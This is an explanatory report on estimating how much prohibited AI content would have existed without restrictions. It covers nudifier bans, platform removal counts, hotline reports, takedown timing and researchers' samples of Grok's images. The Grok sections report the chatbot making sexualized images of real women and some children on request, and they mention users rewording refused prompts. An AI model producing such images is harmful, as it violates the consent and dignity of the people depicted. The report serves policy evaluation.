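# Estimating counterfactual prevalence to judge whether AI content restrictions work

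## What counterfactual prevalence is and why it cannot be observed

Counterfactual prevalence is the amount of some prohibited content that would have existed over a given period if nobody had restricted it. Governments, online platforms and AI companies now restrict several kinds of AI-generated material, mainly sexual deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered sexual images of real people without their consent), AI-made child sexual abuse material, and AI text that people use without disclosing its source. A restriction may be a law, a platform rule, a filter inside an image generator, a paywall or the shutdown of a website. To find out whether it works, an evaluator has to compare the content that exists with the content that would have existed without it, but nobody can count content that was never made.

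One such restriction, the European Union's ban on nudifiers, took effect on 2 December 2026. Nudifiers are websites, apps or bots that turn an ordinary photo of a person into a nude or sexual one. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites still opened in Germany and Italy that morning, and that the sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Suppose they draw 5 million in October 2027. That figure would mean the ban failed if visits would otherwise have fallen to 4 million, because users were moving from websites to phone apps, but that it did rather well if visits would otherwise have risen to 9 million, because the tools had become cheaper and better.

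### Observed minus counterfactual

Statisticians have a standard way of writing this down. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, drew on earlier work by Donald Rubin and gave each unit of study two potential outcomes. A unit u might be a pupil or a room; here it is a service, a country or the whole internet over some stretch of time. Yt(u) is the outcome if the unit undergoes the treatment, Yc(u) is the outcome if it does not, and the causal effect is the difference, Yt(u) − Yc(u). Since no unit can both undergo a treatment and escape it, nobody ever sees both numbers. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". For content restrictions the definition becomes:

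effect of a restriction = observed prevalence − counterfactual prevalence

The estimated effect of a rule depends heavily on counterfactual prevalence. Suppose users of an image service post 1,000 prohibited items a week, and some months after the service introduces a rule, they post 900. A before-and-after comparison gives a fall of 100, or 10%. But if the weekly count would have grown to 1,500 without the rule, the effect is 900 − 1,500, a reduction of 600, or 40% of what would have been posted. The same observed figures also fit a rule with no effect, if interest was fading and the count would have fallen to 900 anyway.

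"Without the restriction" must also be defined, because, as Holland stressed, a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. A world without the EU ban still contains the app stores' own rules and the laws of member states, so the ban's effect is whatever it adds to those. Sometimes events happen too close together to separate their effects. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) study the House of Representatives' passage of a US law and the closure of MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, which happened within a week of each other. They treat the two events as one compound intervention, and their counterfactual is a world with neither.

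Evaluators cannot observe counterfactual prevalence, so they make assumptions that let them use another number in its place. One is temporal stability, the assumption that the outcome without the treatment would be the same whenever it was measured. People assume this when they flick a light switch and conclude that the switch turned on the light, and every simple before-and-after comparison depends on it. Another is unit homogeneity, the assumption that two units would respond alike, so that one can show what would have happened to the other. Randomisation provides the strongest basis for comparison because it makes the treated and untreated groups comparable on average, but countries are not randomly assigned to ban nudifiers. Holland stated bluntly that all these approaches rest on assumptions that are usually untestable, so evaluators can only make them plausible.

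### Displacement and the net effect

Suppose the invented rule kept 600 items a week off the service, but 400 of them turned up on other services because of the rule. This is displacement, in which a restriction moves activity to another service, place, time or method instead of ending it. The net effect is the change on the restricted service plus the change the restriction causes everywhere else, here −600 + 400, a fall of 200 items a week. Someone who only compared totals before and after the rule would see a rise from 1,000 items to 1,300, made up of 900 on the old service and 400 new ones elsewhere, and might well conclude that the rule had made things worse.

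The vocabulary of displacement comes from criminology. *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists changes of time, place, target, tactic and offence. With sexual deepfakes, a user blocked by one nudifier might wait for the filter to loosen, go to another site, pick a classmate instead of a celebrity, run a model on a home computer, or give up on AI and harass the person in some other way. The guide also separates benign displacement, where the displaced activity does less harm than before, from malign displacement, where it does more. A net effect measured in items can therefore hide a change in harm. If the 400 displaced items all depicted children, harm could have risen even though the total fell by 200 items.

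Diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement, is a fall in activity where the restriction does not apply. If the invented rule frightened the operators of other services into cleaning up, and their count fell by 100 a week with no displacement, the net effect would be a fall of 700 a week.

Offline crime prevention often does not displace crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review by the criminologists Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects. Across 572 examinations, displacement appeared in 26% and diffusion in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall assessment, the displaced crime tended to be smaller than the reduction the projects achieved.

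It is doubtful how far this applies to AI content. The guide says the figures are low partly because offenders prefer places and methods they know, and moving takes effort. Online, finding another nudifier may take only one search. On the other hand, the guide expects opportunists to give up more readily than committed offenders, and a teenager who found an app by browsing a store is more of an opportunist than a regular on a deepfake forum. It also warns that displacement can go undetected when offenders move to places from which no data are available, which include much of the internet.

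Displacement also biases the estimate when the evaluator uses another service as the comparison. Suppose a neighbouring service also had 1,000 prohibited items a week and would also have grown to 1,500, but it receives all 400 displaced items and ends at 1,900. Comparing 900 with 1,900, the evaluator concludes that the rule cut the weekly count by 1,000. The rule actually cut it by 600 on the restricted service and by 200 across both services. The estimate is too large because the rule itself raised the count on the comparison service.

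### Four meanings of prevalence

So far prevalence has meant a count of items. It can also mean the prohibited share of all content, the prohibited share of what people view, or how many people are depicted, as a count or as a share of some population.

Platforms tend to prefer views. Facebook (2019) explained that it measures how much violating content people see, so that a post with a million views is a million times likelier to enter the sample than a post with one. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest runs daily and give the definition as a formula:

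prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Cⱼ is the number of views item j received on a given day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. An item that nobody views adds nothing to prevalence. The team wanted a measure that does not depend on user reports, because people rarely report content they went looking for. It also found that reports and prevalence correlate only weakly.

A single restriction can push these measures in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, a generator makes a million images a week, 10,000 of them prohibited, and would keep doing so without intervention. The company puts it behind a paywall, casual users leave, and output drops to 200,000 images a week, 3,000 of them prohibited. The number of prohibited images has fallen by 70%, but their share of all images has risen from 1% to 1.5%. The company could accurately report the first figure, and a campaigner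 could accurately report the second.

A search engine can reduce views of content without reducing the number of items online. After Google lowered the ranking of deepfake pornography sites in 2024, search traffic from the United States to the two largest sites "plummeted", according to the Bloomberg report quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024). Lowering a site's ranking doesn't delete its videos, so all of them could have stayed online.

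The number of people depicted can also change differently from the number of images or videos. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) cites university researchers' finding that MrDeepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. If moderators had deleted all but one video of each person, the number of videos would have fallen by about nine-tenths, but the number of people depicted would have stayed the same. A filter that blocks only famous faces could reduce the total number of images while increasing the number of victims who are private individuals.

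Even observed prevalence is an estimate when the content is rare. Suppose software labels a sample, catching 90% of prohibited items and wrongly flagging 1% of innocent ones, and flags 1.5% of the sample overall. A standard correction, which Dobi and colleagues include as an option, subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. This gives (1.5 − 1) / (90 − 1), or about 0.56%, which means roughly two-thirds of the flags were mistakes. A small change in the software's error rate between the periods before and after a rule takes effect could be mistaken for the rule's effect.

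### Where restrictions act

Which measure changes depends largely on where the restriction applies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps eleven kinds of technology behind sexual deepfakes, from training datasets to payment processors. Four of these come up most often.

The first is the model, the software that makes the image. Developers can filter its training data or its outputs, and the sites where they share models can refuse to host some of them. In 2025 Civitai, one such site, banned models built on the likeness of real people. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing site, according to Ding and colleagues. That figure counts displaced models and doesn't measure how many images were displaced. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's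 finding that seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman on a plain request, and that only 3% had any moderation.

App stores and advertisers control how new users find the tools. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reported that searches in both major app stores no longer returned certain nudify apps by June 2026. Yet in October the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could reach 135 such apps. Apps kept working on the test phones after the stores removed them, so removal may reduce new downloads long before it reduces use. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 such ads on Meta's platforms in 2025, although the company had promised a crackdown that June.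 The count shows that ads got past the crackdown, but not that the crackdown had no effect, because nobody knows how many ads would have run without it.

Hosting platforms decide what stays online after someone has made it. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 applies at this stage, requiring platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. Such a rule can greatly reduce views without changing how many images people make.

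The law can act at any of these points or on the individual user. Of the 63 US state laws that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly target technology companies or tools; the vast majority target people who create, solicit or share the images. The EU ban targets the AI systems. Ding and colleagues also call for research into how a restriction at one point affects the others, which we would need to know to estimate its net effect.

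### Why before-and-after figures mislead for AI content

Temporal stability is a fair assumption for a light switch, but it fails for AI content in at least two ways, which work in opposite directions.

The tools keep improving. Face-swapping in the 2010s took skill and gave inconsistent results, whereas a nudifier now needs one photo and a few minutes, and new image and video models appear from month to month. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI-generated sexual content has become more prevalent. When the underlying trend is upward, last month's count underestimates the counterfactual, so a before-and-after comparison makes a good rule look weak, as in the example of the invented service.

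Use also rises in bursts set off by publicity. After Elon Musk posted pictures made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, its output there rose from 311,762 images in nine days to more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to Conger and colleagues. Restrictions tend to arrive near the peak of a burst, because the same publicity feeds the outcry that leads to them. Some of the later decline would have happened anyway as people lost interest, but a before-and-after comparison attributes all of it to the restriction. An evaluator who has only the before and after counts therefore cannot tell whether they understate or exaggerate the restriction's effect.

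Outsiders cannot see some of this content, because a person who uses a nudifier may keep the result on a phone or send it to a few friends. When X limited what Grok would post publicly, the limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still generate sexual images in private. A count of public posts can therefore fall while people keep making the images. For the nudifier sites, outsiders have visit figures, but they cannot tell from these how many images the visitors made or whether the people in them consented. Mantzarlis argues that for the EU ban to work, regulators will need either full access to how the sites process uploaded photos or a legal way to test the sites with real photos donated by volunteers.

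## Counts published by platforms, AI companies and hotlines

People without access to a service's internal data usually start with the figures it publishes or the totals from the hotlines it reports to. These numbers are large and appear every few months, but they count different things, and only some separate AI-generated content from other content.

### Items removed

TikTok's figures are typical. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), users published more than 42.2 billion videos on TikTok between April and June 2026, and the company removed about 188.3 million of them, or 0.4%. It removed 99.5% of those before any user reported them and 92.7% within 24 hours of posting. It also restored about 6.3 million videos after appeals, so the removal total includes many that broke no rule.

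TikTok has a category for edited media and AI-generated content. In Kenya, it removed nearly 11,000 videos under that policy in the quarter, about 1.5% of its removals there. The global share is less clear. Pakistan Press Foundation's *TikTok removes over 22 million videos in Pakistan for community guideline breaches* gives 1.8% for the last quarter of 2025, which would be about 3.2 million videos. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* gives 34.4% for the quarter before. The two figures are almost certainly based on different definitions, since the share of AI videos in TikTok's removals surely did not fall that far in three months. The earlier quarter's five category shares also add up to almost 116%, while the same five add up to 35% in the later quarter.

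Other platforms publish less detailed breakdowns. According to Google's *Transparency Center*, YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025. The center's log of reporting changes shows that YouTube files some "technically manipulated content" under misinformation, along with false medical claims. YouTube explains in its answers to common questions that its totals leave out removals for privacy violations, so they would not include a sexual deepfake that a woman had taken down through a privacy complaint. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers removals, appeals and restored posts for adult nudity and sexual activity, but has no separate line for AI-generated images.

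Even a clean AI category would leave a deeper difficulty. A removal count depends both on how much prohibited content people post and on how hard the service looks for it. Leaving mistaken removals aside:

items removed = prohibited items posted × share of them that the service finds and removes

Suppose users post 10,000 prohibited images a month and the service finds 30%, so it removes 3,000. A year later, after a new rule, users post 8,000 and better software finds 60%, so the service removes 4,800. Removals have risen by 60% even though users posted 20% fewer prohibited images. If the company instead laid off half its moderators, removals would drop and the images would stay up. Changes in detection affect real counts too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* attributes a rise in Facebook's child-endangerment removals to better detection of viral posts.

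A service that knew it caught 60% of these images could divide its 4,800 removals by 0.6 to get the 8,000 that users posted. But that is the number posted with the rule in place, and the service can't tell from its removal count how many images users would have posted without the rule.

What Meta calls the proactive rate is the share of removed content that the company found before anyone reported it, not the share of all violating content that it catches. For hate speech on Facebook this rate rose from 23.6% to over 97%, according to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), which concedes that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". In internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen made public, Facebook's own researchers estimated that the company acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech, according to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency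 report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*. Facebook disputed the claims drawn from these documents, but the estimate is compatible with a proactive rate of 97%. If users write 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 40, of which its software found 39 first, the proactive rate is 97.5% and 960 posts are still up. TikTok's 99.5% is also a proactive rate.

The number of nudifier ads a platform removes tells us little about how many there would have been without enforcement. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 344,000 ads for such apps between November 2025 and January 2026. Adding the ads that Indicator found running on Meta's platforms in 2025 would not give the number without enforcement, because the periods differ, Indicator could count only the ads it found, and advertisers can resubmit rejected ads.

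### Share of views

Meta's prevalence and YouTube's violative view rate both estimate the share of views that go to prohibited content. They are better measures for this purpose because reviewers label a sample of views, so neither figure depends on what the company caught. Facebook listed the ways a prohibited post can get views: the company finds the post after people have seen it, people see it while it waits for review, a reviewer wrongly leaves it up, or nobody ever finds it. A removal count misses the last two.

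Meta's latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10% to 0.11% two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the fall to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement, which may well be right. Over the same six months, however, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from about 0.15% of views to about 0.20%, which Meta attributes to world events. If outside events can move that category by 0.05 points in half a year, they might also account for some of the 0.03-point fall in nudity and sexual activity.

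Changes in measurement can be just as large. On Instagram, the measured share of views that were of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta wrote that the share only "appeared to increase", because it had improved its reviewers' training and workflow, which changed how they labelled the samples. An outsider who knew that Instagram had tightened a rule on AI images that autumn, but didn't know about the training, could have concluded that the rule had backfired.

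YouTube's rate was 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000, when YouTube (2021) first published it. It excludes spam and live broadcasts. YouTube reports the rate with a 95% confidence interval but warns that the interval doesn't account for reviewers' errors, so the true uncertainty is greater.

The violative view rate can also mislead anyone evaluating a new restriction. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that the rate will increase when the guidelines expand to cover a new type of content. YouTube recorded a slight rise in 2025 when it tightened its policy on online gambling. If a platform bans a type of AI video on 1 June, views of such videos count as violations in June but not in May, so the measured share goes up on the day the ban begins even if nobody has changed what they post or watch. The platform could correct for this by relabelling its May sample under the June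 rules, if it had kept the sample.

### Reports to hotlines

Most public statistics on child sexual abuse material come from hotlines. The largest is the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States. US companies must by law report to it any suspected material they become aware of. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

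NCMEC has tracked reports linked to generative AI since 2023, and counted 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Reports rose 22-fold from 2024 to 2025, but the problem may not have grown as much, because the link to AI can be loose. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, the total covers images and videos that its staff labelled as AI-generated, and also other files, chats and activity in which generative AI played some part.

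Amazon made more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports linked to AI in 2025, after scanning the data it uses to train AI models. The total rose by about 1.43 million from 2024 to 2025, so Amazon accounts for about 77% of the rise. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying it set up this reporting channel in 2024, so some of that year's 67,000 reports may also be Amazon's. If all of them were, Amazon would still account for about 72% of the rise.

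Amazon's reports concerned photographs and videos of real abuse that had ended up in training data. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the 380,000 reports Amazon filed in the first half of 2025 came from software that compared files with a database of known abuse material, and Amazon said none of the matches was AI-generated. Many may not have been abuse material, because Amazon deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold with "a high percentage of false positives", a spokesperson told reporters (The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, 2026). So roughly three quarters of the growth in the best-known statistic on AI and child abuse did not come from people using AI to make abuse images.

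Without Amazon, about 400,000 reports remain, still some six times the 2024 total. According to NCMEC, more than 182,000 of them involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. It has also identified more than 275 victims of such material since 2023. But even the 182,000 figure depends on detection as well as prevalence, and detection was changing. In its report for July to December 2024, Anthropic described finding known abuse material by matching uploads against a database. By a later edition, it had added classifiers, programs that can also recognise new images. That change would produce more reports even if users uploaded the same files.

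Growth in these counts also depends on the unit. OpenAI filed 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to TechStory, a 79-fold rise. The number of pieces of content covered by those reports rose 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. OpenAI notes that it may file several reports on one user or one image, and that follow-up reports count towards the total. It filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

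A law can also be designed to increase such a count. The REPORT Act of 2024 required US companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, and reports of trafficking rose by 323% in 2025. NCMEC credits the Act with revealing how much trafficking was already happening. Using reports as the measure of harm would make it look as though the Act had quadrupled child trafficking.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, counts reports of AI-generated material itself, which is closer to what an evaluator needs. It found more than 8,000 in the first half of 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*. NCMEC's 22-fold rise may still be partly real, since the two organisations receive reports from different companies and members of the public. But counts affected by such different detection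 efforts cannot establish the trend that would have continued without a restriction.

### Refused requests and banned accounts

AI companies can count the requests their chatbots and image generators refuse, a figure that platforms lack. OpenAI stated that it had refused about 250,000 requests for images of US candidates before the 2024 election. This is not necessarily the number of images that would have existed without the refusals.

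The number of refusals in a filter's log can differ from the number of images the filter prevents, most obviously because users who are refused often reword the request and try again. For example, 250,000 refusals might come from 50,000 people who each tried five times. Without the filter, each would have got an image on the first attempt and perhaps made one more, for a total of 100,000. People who never ask because they know the filter exists don't appear in the log at all. If there are 100,000 of them and each would also have made two images, the counterfactual is 300,000 images. If 10,000 images slipped past the filter, it reduced the number made on the service by 290,000. If the refused and deterred users made 120,000 images with other generators, the net reduction is 170,000.

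None of these invented totals is 250,000, and other equally plausible guesses would give totals far above or below it. If the filter had deterred no users, for example, it would have prevented only 90,000 images on the service. Not all the prevented images would have been harmful either, since a request for a picture of a candidate might be for a birthday card rather than a deceptive advertisement. Similarly, NCMEC lists more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of users attempting to generate abuse material, but the number of separate people behind them could be much smaller.

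Counts of banned accounts measure content even less directly. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans from January to June 2026. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans and 36,000 appeals, of which about 1,500 succeeded. The tenfold increase in bans could reflect more users, more abuse, better detection or people who open a new account after each ban. The counts also include bans for every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so they cannot measure abusive images or undisclosed AI text.

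### What a takedown deadline prevents

Removal rules invite a different calculation, because the content did exist and the evaluator only has to estimate the views it would have gone on to collect. Suppose views of a post decay with a half-life h, so that the post gets half of all its views in the first h hours, half of the rest in the next h hours, and so on. After t hours it has had a share 1 − 2^(−t/h) of its lifetime views. Removing it at that moment prevents the remainder:

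share of views prevented = 2^(−t/h)

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, quote estimates of the half-life of posts on six platforms. The table shows the formula's results for these half-lives when posts are removed 24 and 48 hours after posting. Schneider and Rizoiu take 24 hours as the European standard, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act sets a limit of 48 hours after a report.

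| Platform | Half-life of a post | Views prevented by removal at 24 hours | Views prevented by removal at 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (then Twitter) | 24 minutes | practically none | practically none |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 0.007% | practically none |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 44% | 19% |
| LinkedIn | 24 hours | 50% | 25% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 92% | 85% |
| Pinterest | 3.75 months | 99.4% | 98.8% |

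On X, 24 hours is 60 half-lives, so a post removed then has already received nearly all the views it would ever get. On YouTube, removal at 24 hours prevents most of the views. The formula also converts an observed view count into a counterfactual one. A post with 1,000 views when the platform removes it at 24 hours would have reached about 1,770 on Instagram and about 13,200 on YouTube.

The table overstates the law's effect in one respect, because a legal deadline usually runs from the report rather than from posting. If a victim finds an image three days after it was posted on Instagram and the platform removes it 48 hours later, six half-lives have passed, and the removal prevents less than 2% of the views.

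In another respect the table is too harsh, because attention does not die away so neatly. Schneider and Rizoiu fitted a model instead of using this formula. Their data were tweets from the second half of 2022 under two political hashtags, one on climate denial and one on nationalist politics. In their model each post sets off further posts, and reactions have a long tail, so a few people are still responding days later. The typical half-life for the climate hashtag was only 7.5 minutes, yet by their equations about 14% of the direct reactions to a post arrive after 24 hours.

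Chains of replies and reposts increase the benefit of removal. A climate post directly caused 0.75 further posts on average, and each of those caused 0.75 more, and so on, so the whole tree averaged 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 posts, including the original. Removing every harmful post at 24 hours lowers 0.75 to about 0.65 and the tree to about 2.8 posts, a reduction of 29%. For the nationalist hashtag, where each post caused only 0.44 others, the reduction is 13%. With removal at 48 hours, the same equations give reductions of about 26% and 12%, so in this model waiting a second day makes removal only slightly less effective.

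The two approaches therefore disagree about X, where one gives practically nothing and the other gives 13% to 29%. The long-tailed model is more believable because it was fitted to real posts, but those posts were political arguments that people repost in public. A deepfake of a schoolgirl may instead spread through private group chats, where friends save it to their phones, and deleting the original does not remove those copies. Both calculations also start from existing posts, so neither includes images that people never posted because they expected the platform to remove them.

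### What the Digital Services Act adds

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish much of this in a common form. Their reports must cover orders from national authorities, notices from users, moderation on the services' own initiative, complaints, and the use of automated tools, with an estimate of those tools' errors. AI companies now publish these reports too. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) follows the EU's standard templates, and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* introduces a report covering all of 2025.

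Large platforms must also send the European Commission a short explanation of each removal for a public database. One entry from May 2026, the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), records a video that TikTok removed as misinformation. The standard explanation covers both hoaxes and misleading AI-generated content, so a reader cannot tell whether this video involved AI.

*EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, concludes that reporting under the Act gives no meaningful insight into platforms' moderation decisions. This criticism is fair for estimating counterfactual prevalence, because the Act requires counts of what companies did, and none of those counts is a share of views. As a general claim it is too sweeping, since the common templates at least let readers compare one company's notices with another's.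 The scope of the totals also changes. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights, but that total can't be compared with the previous one because it was the first to include comments.

Random samples of views would help most, if platforms kept samples from before a restriction, labelled both periods under the same rules, and marked AI-generated images of real people. Measuring rare content this way requires very large samples. If 0.075% of views break a rule, a simple random sample of 100,000 views contains about 75 violations, and chance alone would put the estimate anywhere between roughly 0.06% and 0.09%. If one view in a million shows a sexual deepfake, the same sample will probably contain none.

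Pinterest's system, which Dobi and colleagues describe, avoids much of this cost. Software picks suspicious and widely viewed items more often, and the estimate then gives those items less weight, so an item with a hundred times the usual chance of selection counts for a hundredth as much. The labelled sample contains many more violations, and the estimate remains unbiased. Pinterest draws one such sample a day and breaks it down by type of content, and other platforms could do the same.

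For AI companies, the equivalent would be a log of refusals by user, with names replaced by codes. It would show how many different people asked, how often each tried again, whether any attempt succeeded and whether the person then stopped using the service. An evaluator could compare the weeks before and after a filter changed to see how many people had been making the prohibited images and how many gave up. The log would not show where they went next, or include people who heard about the filter and never opened an account.

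## Samples of Grok's images before and after X restricted them

Outsiders can draw their own random samples when a service publishes its output automatically. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X that publicly answers anyone who addresses it. If a man asked it to undress the woman in someone else's photo, the result appeared in the replies under that photo, where researchers could count it. Several groups counted such images in the winter of 2025–26, some before X restricted them and some after. Their estimates of the share of Grok's images that were sexualized range from 3% to 85%, but the restrictions explain only part of that gap.

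### From the edit button to the technical limits

xAI gave the account the ability to make images in March 2025 and to edit users' photos about a month later, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation into both companies. On 23 and 24 December X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the platform. Requests to undress people had been growing all month, and they exploded in the last days of December, after Musk promoted the feature. On Conger and colleagues' figures, the account went from about 35,000 images a day to about 490,000. The companies told the Canadian investigators that they began looking into the problem on 28 December, the day the account posted an apology for a sexualized image of two young girls.

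On 9 January 2026 (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), X began letting only paying subscribers use the account to make or edit images. On 14 January it announced technical limits. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from a European research group, gives the date as the 15th, probably because of time zones. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X said the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Grok would also refuse to generate new images of real people in such clothing, but only where the law forbids them.

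Governments acted in the same fortnight. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, the British regulator Ofcom opened another on 12 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok the same day. Musk had warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Any of this could also have reduced the number of images.

### What each group counted

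The first sample came from AI Forensics. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images, not selected for content, that Grok's account had made for 8,500 users. A Google vision model judged whether each image showed a person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days (*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, 2026). Using an AI tool, it found 12,995 images of photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids, a count that scales up to about 3 million. In a separate search, the group checked ages manually and found 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

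Conger and colleagues ran two models over 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They meant their estimate of 41%, or 1.8 million images, as a conservative minimum. TechSpot reported a higher estimate from the researcher Genevieve Oh, who calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized.

Only one large sample comes from the months after the restrictions. After X declined their request for data under the Digital Services Act, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, set up ten accounts that visited the page of Grok's public replies at random times every day for 37 days and saved the latest twenty or so conversations each time. This gave them 2 million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the images could still be retrieved for 50,041. An AI model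 compared the images before and after each edit and flagged likely sexual deepfakes, and a person then reviewed every flag.

| Source | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Image of a person in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic sexualized image of any person | 65% of 20,000 images |
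| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualized image of a woman | At least 41% of images |
| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | Image of a person in minimal attire | Under 10% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversation in which a user explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok complied | 3.05% of 50,041 conversations |

The 65% in the second row and the 3% in the last row measure different things, so the 62-point difference between them does not show how much the restrictions cut the sexualized share. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not look at the requests, so its 65% includes invented people, users who asked for pictures of themselves, and photos that already showed swimwear. Fontana and colleagues left most of these out. If 300 of every 1,000 images in early January showed a real person whom somebody had explicitly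 asked Grok to sexualize, the January figure to compare with 3% would be 30%, not 65%. Nobody knows the real number. Fontana and colleagues also count conversations rather than images, so a user who obtains five images in one exchange counts once.

Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether sexual deepfakes became more or less common, because all their data come from after the restrictions. Only the two figures from AI Forensics, 53% before the paywall and under 10% after it, use the same definition for both periods.

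### Sampling error

For a share p in a random sample of n images, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Of the 20,000 images sampled, 12,995 were sexualized, so p is 0.65 and the interval runs from 64.3% to 65.6%, or 2.97 to 3.03 million images. The estimate for children is much less certain because it rests on 101 images. Its interval runs from 0.41% to 0.60%, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. Chance alone could therefore put the estimate of 3 million off by about 1% and the estimate of 23,000 off by about 20%.

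The formula assumes that each image is an independent draw, which is not quite true here because Bouchaud's users had 2.4 images each on average, and someone who asks for one bikini picture is likely to ask for another. If each user's images were all alike, the sample would contain at most 8,500 independent observations, and the margin of error around 53% would grow from 0.7 to at least 1.1 percentage points.

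A few heavy users affect an estimate much more when the content is rare. The standard formula gives an interval of 2.9% to 3.2% around Fontana and colleagues' 3.05%. But nine people accounted for 20.3% of the confirmed cases, about 310 conversations, and without them the share would have been about 2.4%. If X had happened to ban them in February, an evaluator could have mistaken the drop for the effect of a better filter.

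### Classifier error

The Center for Countering Digital Hate gives the accuracy of its AI tool as an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines the proportion of flagged images that are truly sexualized with the proportion of sexualized images that the tool catches. The standard correction for a tool's mistakes, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen formula, needs the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately:

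true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Two different tools could both score 95% on this mix of images. If the tool catches every sexualized image but also wrongly flags 15% of the others, the true share of sexualized images is (65 − 15) / (100 − 15), or 59%. If it wrongly flags none but misses 9.5% of the sexualized images, the true share is 65 / 90.5, or 72%. The published score is therefore consistent with anything from 2.7 to 3.3 million sexualized images, a range ten times as wide as the range from sampling error.

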